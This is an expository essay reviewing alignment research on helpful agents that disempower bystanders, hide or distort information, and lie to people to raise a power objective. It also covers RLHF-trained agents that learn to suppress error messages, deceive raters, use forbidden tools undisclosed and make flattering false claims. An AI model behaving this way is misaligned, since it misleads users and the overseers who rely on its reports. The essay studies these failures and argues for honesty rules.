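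An assistant that empowers its user may take power from other people nearby. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal, and got a new one whenever they reached it. One type of assistant maximized the user's effective empowerment over three steps, estimated from simulated random movements. The other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither assistant received any reward for the bystander's power.

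Yang and colleagues count a bystander as disempowered if her effective empowerment over the whole trial is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They tested 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. These are the shares of layouts in which the bystander lost power:

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
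| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because her movements got in the way of the user's goal. The empowering assistant had less reason to stop her because its estimate of empowerment already assumed that other people would move at random. If so, replacing that crude assumption with a more accurate model of the bystander might remove her protection.

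The assistants also did harm in less obvious ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the trial. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stayed in it until the user came that way. A third left the bystander stuck in a corner because the user had nothing to gain from freeing her. None of these bystanders could ask for help or tell the assistant that it was in the way.

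The percentages depend on how the researchers set up the comparison. Their program chose layouts in which boxes could trap the user, so that she would need help. The reference assistant moved at random and sometimes freed people by luck, so an assistant that did nothing could count as disempowering a bystander. The simulated people also never adapted to being blocked, whereas real people would.

Yang and colleagues first tried to remedy this by having the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this objective on 110 more layouts. The original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, and the new objective increased her empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached her goals more often, but the user reached hers less often. The assistant needs a model of what each bystander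 can do, which is harder to get in a crowd, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each person.

Heitzig and Potham's objective is another remedy because it gives more weight to people with little power. With their 2025 settings, a person with W bits contributes −2^(−W) to a total that the agent tries to raise. Two people with one bit each contribute −½ − ½ = −1. If the bystander drops to zero bits, she alone contributes −1. The user's contribution is always negative, so the total falls below −1 however much power the user gains. Under a plain sum of bits, two extra bits for the user would more than make up for the bystander's loss. The key-and-door experiment involved only one person, so it didn't test whether a trained agent would protect a bystander.

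## When would a helpful agent hide or distort information?

An agent can have a reason to hide something from a person even when they have exactly the same goal. Suppose the coffee in the drinks machine is stale and the agent has no way of saying so. It can leave the COFFEE button dark so that the visitor presses TEA. She sees less than she would with both labels lit, but she gets a better drink.

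In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study assistance games in which the person and the agent may each see only part of the world. They call an action *observation interference* if another action would have had the same effects and earned the same reward, but given the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if she could produce the second from the first by dropping or scrambling some of it. They distinguish this from deception because a person who knows the agent's policy can still assign the right probabilities to what she can't see, so she is less certain than she could be but not misled. Someone who doesn't know the policy, like most users of a real assistant, could be misled.

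### Hiding options to convey something

An agent never needs to hide or distort information if it has none that the person lacks. In one example, an agent installs software on a remote machine where logging is switched off. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does better to do nothing and get 0. The agent's best policy is to switch logging on first. This reveals its errors, so she can skip the experiment after a failure, and the average rises to 0.5.

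The result changes when the agent has information it can't tell the person directly. Suppose the person asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. Six are available, but only two work with her other software. The agent knows which two, and it can remove versions from the list but can't send her a message. If she picks at random from the full list, she succeeds one time in three. If the agent removes the four incompatible versions, she succeeds every time, without realizing that the agent has changed the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games like this one, every optimal pair of policies involves interference.

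This seems to contradict the rule that free information can't make a decision worse. They resolve the conflict by looking at the agent's whole policy. If the person knows that the agent removes exactly the versions that won't work, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the agent's policy, viewed as a whole, does not interfere. The proof replaces an interfering policy with a more informative one and lets the person ignore whatever the agent used to hide, so she can do at least as well as before.

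The agent also loses this incentive if it can send unlimited messages that take no time or effort, because it can then show the full list and name the versions that work. But real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text.

### Faking a choice to learn a preference

In the second kind of case, the person has information that the agent needs. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job, and the agent will later have to choose one for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. If both of today's computers have ordinary processors, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. So the agent makes one of them look like a graphics machine and learns from her choice which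 type she prefers.

Most people would call this a trick. She believes she is getting something that isn't available, and she may end up with the brand she likes less. Letting the agent send her messages doesn't remove the incentive, because the agent lacks information that she has. She could remove it by using her choice as a code, for example by picking the first computer whenever she prefers graphics machines. But she and the agent would need to agree on the code beforehand, and she would sometimes have to pick the computer she likes less.

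The simpler remedy is for her to state her preference. Emmons and colleagues prove that when she and the agent can communicate freely in both directions, some optimal pair of policies lets her choose naturally while the agent never interferes. In the assistance game of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), it is always best for the person to report her preferences honestly, because the agent uses the report only to serve her.

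Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before every decision would be a burden. That is true for a long series of unrelated choices, but in their example one question about graphics chips would cover all the later choices. The case for faking a choice is therefore weak for any agent that can hold a conversation.

### Simplifying for someone who makes mistakes

The third incentive needs no private information on either side. A person must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The agent can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which tells her only which setting is better. After reading the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she does slightly better with the summary:

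| What she reads | Right choice when it is worth 1 | Right choice when it is worth 7 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 73% | 99.9% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 98% | 98% | 3.93 |

The summary is worth more than the manual only because the model assumes that people choose more carefully when they think more is at stake. The summary overstates the stakes when they are low and understates them when they are high, and the overstatement helps more than the understatement hurts. Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include length. With β = 0.5, the manual is worth 3.71 and the summary 3.52. If the person always chose the better setting, the two texts would be equally good. An agent therefore needs a good estimate of how reliable the person is before it can tell which text would help her more.

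In a simulation of shopping, this incentive can lead the agent to hide every product but one. There are five products, each worth the sum of two scores between 0 and 1. The person sees the first score of every product, and the agent sees the second score of some. Suppose the agent sees two of the second scores. If the person picks at random, she gets a product worth 1 on average, and hiding everything except the agent's favourite raises this to 1.21. But if she reliably picks the product with the highest first score, she averages 1.33 with nothing hidden, so hiding the others would leave her worse off.

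The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting. Hiding as much as possible worked best when the simulated person chose almost at random, and more moderate hiding worked best as she became more reliable. An agent with no private information only did harm when it hid products. No real people took part, but the result suggests that underestimating someone's competence is dangerous because the agent will conclude that it should make her choices for her.

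### When silence would help

Information can also hurt a person because of how others respond to it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game between a defender and an attacker who act at the same time. The defender can guess which of two equally likely states the world is in, or decline to guess. She loses 10 if she guesses wrong, so without help she declines. The attacker's best response to her declining leaves her with 3.

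If we add a helpful agent that can privately tell her the state, she guesses, because guessing correctly is worth 1 more to her than declining, whatever the attacker does. But the attacker expects this and switches to the other move, which leaves her with 2. She would be better off if the agent stayed silent. But once the agent has seen the state, telling her looks helpful whatever the attacker does, so the attacker won't believe the agent will stay silent. She gets 3 again only if the agent makes a binding commitment to say nothing.

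### False beliefs that raise people's power

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an agent with their objective might deliberately give people false beliefs about one another. Their 2026 paper names this risk without analysing it, but a supplement to the 2025 paper works through an example with two people. Imagine them as commuters who arrive together at a narrow station gate, each hoping to catch a train. Each can push ahead or yield. These are their chances of catching the train, with the first commuter's chance given first:

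| | Second yields | Second pushes |
|---|---|---|
| First yields | 75%, 75% | 33%, 100% |
| First pushes | 100%, 33% | 17%, 17% |

Each commuter can push or yield, and does better by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. So if both have correct beliefs and neither chooses at random, one pushes and the other yields. But if the agent tells each that the other will push, both yield and each has a 75% chance.

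Each commuter has only one goal, so with ζ = 2 individual power is twice the logarithm of the chance of success. The agent adds up −2^(−W) over people with W bits each, which gives these totals:

| What happens | Chance of success | Individual power | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pushes, and both expect it | 100% and 33% | 0 and −3.17 bits | −10 |
| Each yields 40% of the time, and both know it | 50% each | −2 bits each | −8 |
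| The agent lies to both, and both yield | 75% each | −0.83 bits each | −3.56 |

The lie scores best, but whether it raises everyone's power depends on what would have happened without it. In the first row, one commuter was certain to catch the train, and the lie lowers that chance to 75%. Both commuters gain only compared with the second row, where neither can tell what the other will do and each chooses at random.

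An honest agent could achieve most of the lie's benefit by tossing a coin in front of both commuters and announcing who should push. Neither would gain by disobeying, and before the coin lands each has a 67% chance of catching the train. The total at that point is −4.5, much closer to the total under the lie than to the total for either honest outcome in the table.

The lie also works badly when repeated. Each commuter has seen the other yield, and if they expect the same the next day, both push, their chances fall to 17%, and the total drops to −72. An agent that looks far enough ahead would account for this, but only if it models people as learning from being misled. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such manipulation is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's combined power, as measured by their formula.

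### A penalty on the gap in beliefs

Both of their papers suggest, in a single sentence, a remedy that adds a penalty to the agent's objective for divergence between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what the agent's model predicts. The 2026 version adds that this would encourage the agent to share its model with people. Neither paper tests the remedy.

The station gate example shows how large the penalty would have to be. To make both commuters yield, the agent only needs each to believe with just over 60% probability that the other will push. Each then assigns slightly less than 40% probability to what the other actually does, a divergence of log₂(1/0.4), or 1.32 bits per person. On the logarithmic scale that the 2026 paper uses for combined power, the lie is worth 1.49 bits more than the first row of the table. The penalty therefore deters this lie only if it subtracts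 more than about 0.56 bits of power for each bit of divergence. Higher stakes would require a heavier penalty, and designers can't work out the right size in advance for situations they haven't thought of.

A heavy penalty on divergence would still leave the agent free to favour one person. It could tell both commuters that the first will push and the second will yield. Both would believe it and act accordingly, so the prediction would come true. The divergence would be zero, and the agent would avoid the penalty even though it had decided who was likely to miss the train.

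The penalty also compares people's beliefs with the agent's model rather than with the facts. If the model is wrong, a person who has a better idea of what her colleague will do counts as mistaken, and the agent gains by talking her out of it. The penalty doesn't cover beliefs about anything other than what people will do, such as whether the milk is fresh. It could also encourage the agent to share what it has learned about other people's plans, which they might prefer to keep private. It is a reasonable defence against one kind of lie, provided the agent can estimate what people believe, but it isn't a general rule of honesty.

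### Looking good to someone who sees only part

So far, the agent has misled people to benefit them. An agent trained on people's approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has a more familiar reason to mislead. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people who compare the agent's outputs see only part of what it did.

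In their main example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can install it normally, install it while suppressing error messages, or skip it. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the job or that it hid a failure. Suppose the installation works half the time and a success is worth 3. A failure that the user can see is worth −1, a hidden one −4 because she finds out later, and skipping the job 0. If a rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, the three policies compare as follows:

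| Policy | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| Skip the job | 0 | −0.4 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors, the worst of the three policies. The rater would have to suspect a hidden failure at least 25% of the time to prevent this. Lang and colleagues call the behaviour *deceptive inflation*, because the agent scores well by making people overestimate its work.

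Too much suspicion from raters causes the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can produce a long log that the user would rather not read. If raters doubt that silence means success, training favours the long log. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

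They prove that an agent trained on ratings must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if three conditions hold: any given state of the world always looks the same to the rater, training picks a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy fails to get top ratings.

Designers could model what the raters can see and correct for it. In four small test cases where ordinary training had failed, this produced the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors. No number of comparisons could show how much the user minded the suppression.

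### Why a shared goal changes the incentive

Laidlaw and colleagues explain that an assistance game removes this reason to mislead because the agent's reward depends on the person's true goal, not on her feedback. Hiding a failure therefore doesn't increase the agent's reward. This is why the agent in Emmons and colleagues' logging example switches the log on, while an agent trained on ratings may learn to suppress it.

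But somebody has to supply the true reward during training. In the Minecraft experiments, a program could count the blocks that matched the blueprint, but a company training an assistant to write reports has nothing comparable to check them against. If it uses people's ratings as the reward, it has RLHF's problem again. The agent also still depends on its model of the person, and the summary and shopping examples show how a wrong model could lead it to withhold useful information.

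Recent experiments with language models suggest that the problem with approval is serious but not inevitable. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) trained agents that could do things their raters wouldn't see. Some already deceived their raters in role-playing and online shopping tasks before this training, and reinforcement learning for task success raised the deception rate to nearly 100% in all the tasks. In a search task, some used forbidden tools without disclosing it. The paper's method, which treats evaluation as a game in which the rater sees only part of what the agent does, brought the rate close to zero. Its agents also completed an average of 15.3% more search tasks and 39.8% more shopping tasks within the rules than the strongest alternatives.

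*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how RLHF changed the claims of a small model, Llama-3-8b. The share of explicitly positive claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown.

The effect of training also depends on the task. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions were less deceptive than their untrained versions, by as much as 70% in conversations about nutrition and 24% in conversations about charity. In more strategic conversations, about housing and dividing up items, they were often more deceptive. All three papers used experimental tasks, so their figures don't show how often commercial assistants mislead users, but they fit the theory's prediction that agents learn to mislead when doing so benefits them.

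### Should honesty be a rule or a result?

Heitzig and Potham want safe behaviour to emerge from a single objective, without designers having to impose each part separately. The best argument for treating honesty this way is that an agent can obey a rule against false statements without being honest, by staying silent about an error or making a true but irrelevant remark. The same rule would forbid the exaggerated tilt indicator in *Assisted Perception*, which helped people keep their craft level. An agent whose objective depends on how well people can act has a reason to correct misunderstandings that no rule covers. Emmons and colleagues' theorem about whole policies supports this view for ideal partners, since the pair loses nothing if the agent's policy keeps the person as well informed as possible.

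Because people aren't ideal partners, however, a helpful agent's objective can favour lying to them. The best argument for a rule against lying is that the agent's model of a person may be wrong when it calculates that a lie would help her. The lie would also deprive her of the information she needs to notice the mistake and correct it.

A rule can also do better than case-by-case judgement even if each judgement is correct. In the game with the attacker, an agent that decides afresh each time leaves the defender with 2, while one with a binding commitment to silence leaves her with 3. The same reasoning applies to honesty. If people know that an agent lies whenever it calculates that a lie would help, they have a reason to doubt its labels and promises too, so those labels and promises give them less power. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) puts honesty first in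 another way, by setting training requirements to make an AI predictor accurate and honest and basing its argument for safety on those requirements.

The case for a rule is stronger when the agent's model of the human is imperfect. But a rule that forbade all hiding would also forbid the filtered list of software versions, which only helps the person. A better rule would apply to the agent's policy and allow a signal only if it would still work when the person knew how the agent chose it. The filtered list and the coin toss at the station pass this test, because they work at least as well once people know how the agent chose them. The fake computer fails because the person would no longer treat the choice as real. Telling each commuter that the other will push fails because they would stop listening. Hiding error messages also fails, because a rater who knew about it would treat an empty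 log as a failed installation.

The test is only useful if people can find out the agent's policy. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could show when they are holding something back and let users override that decision. The package list could end with a line such as "4 versions hidden because they don't work with your software" and a button to show them.
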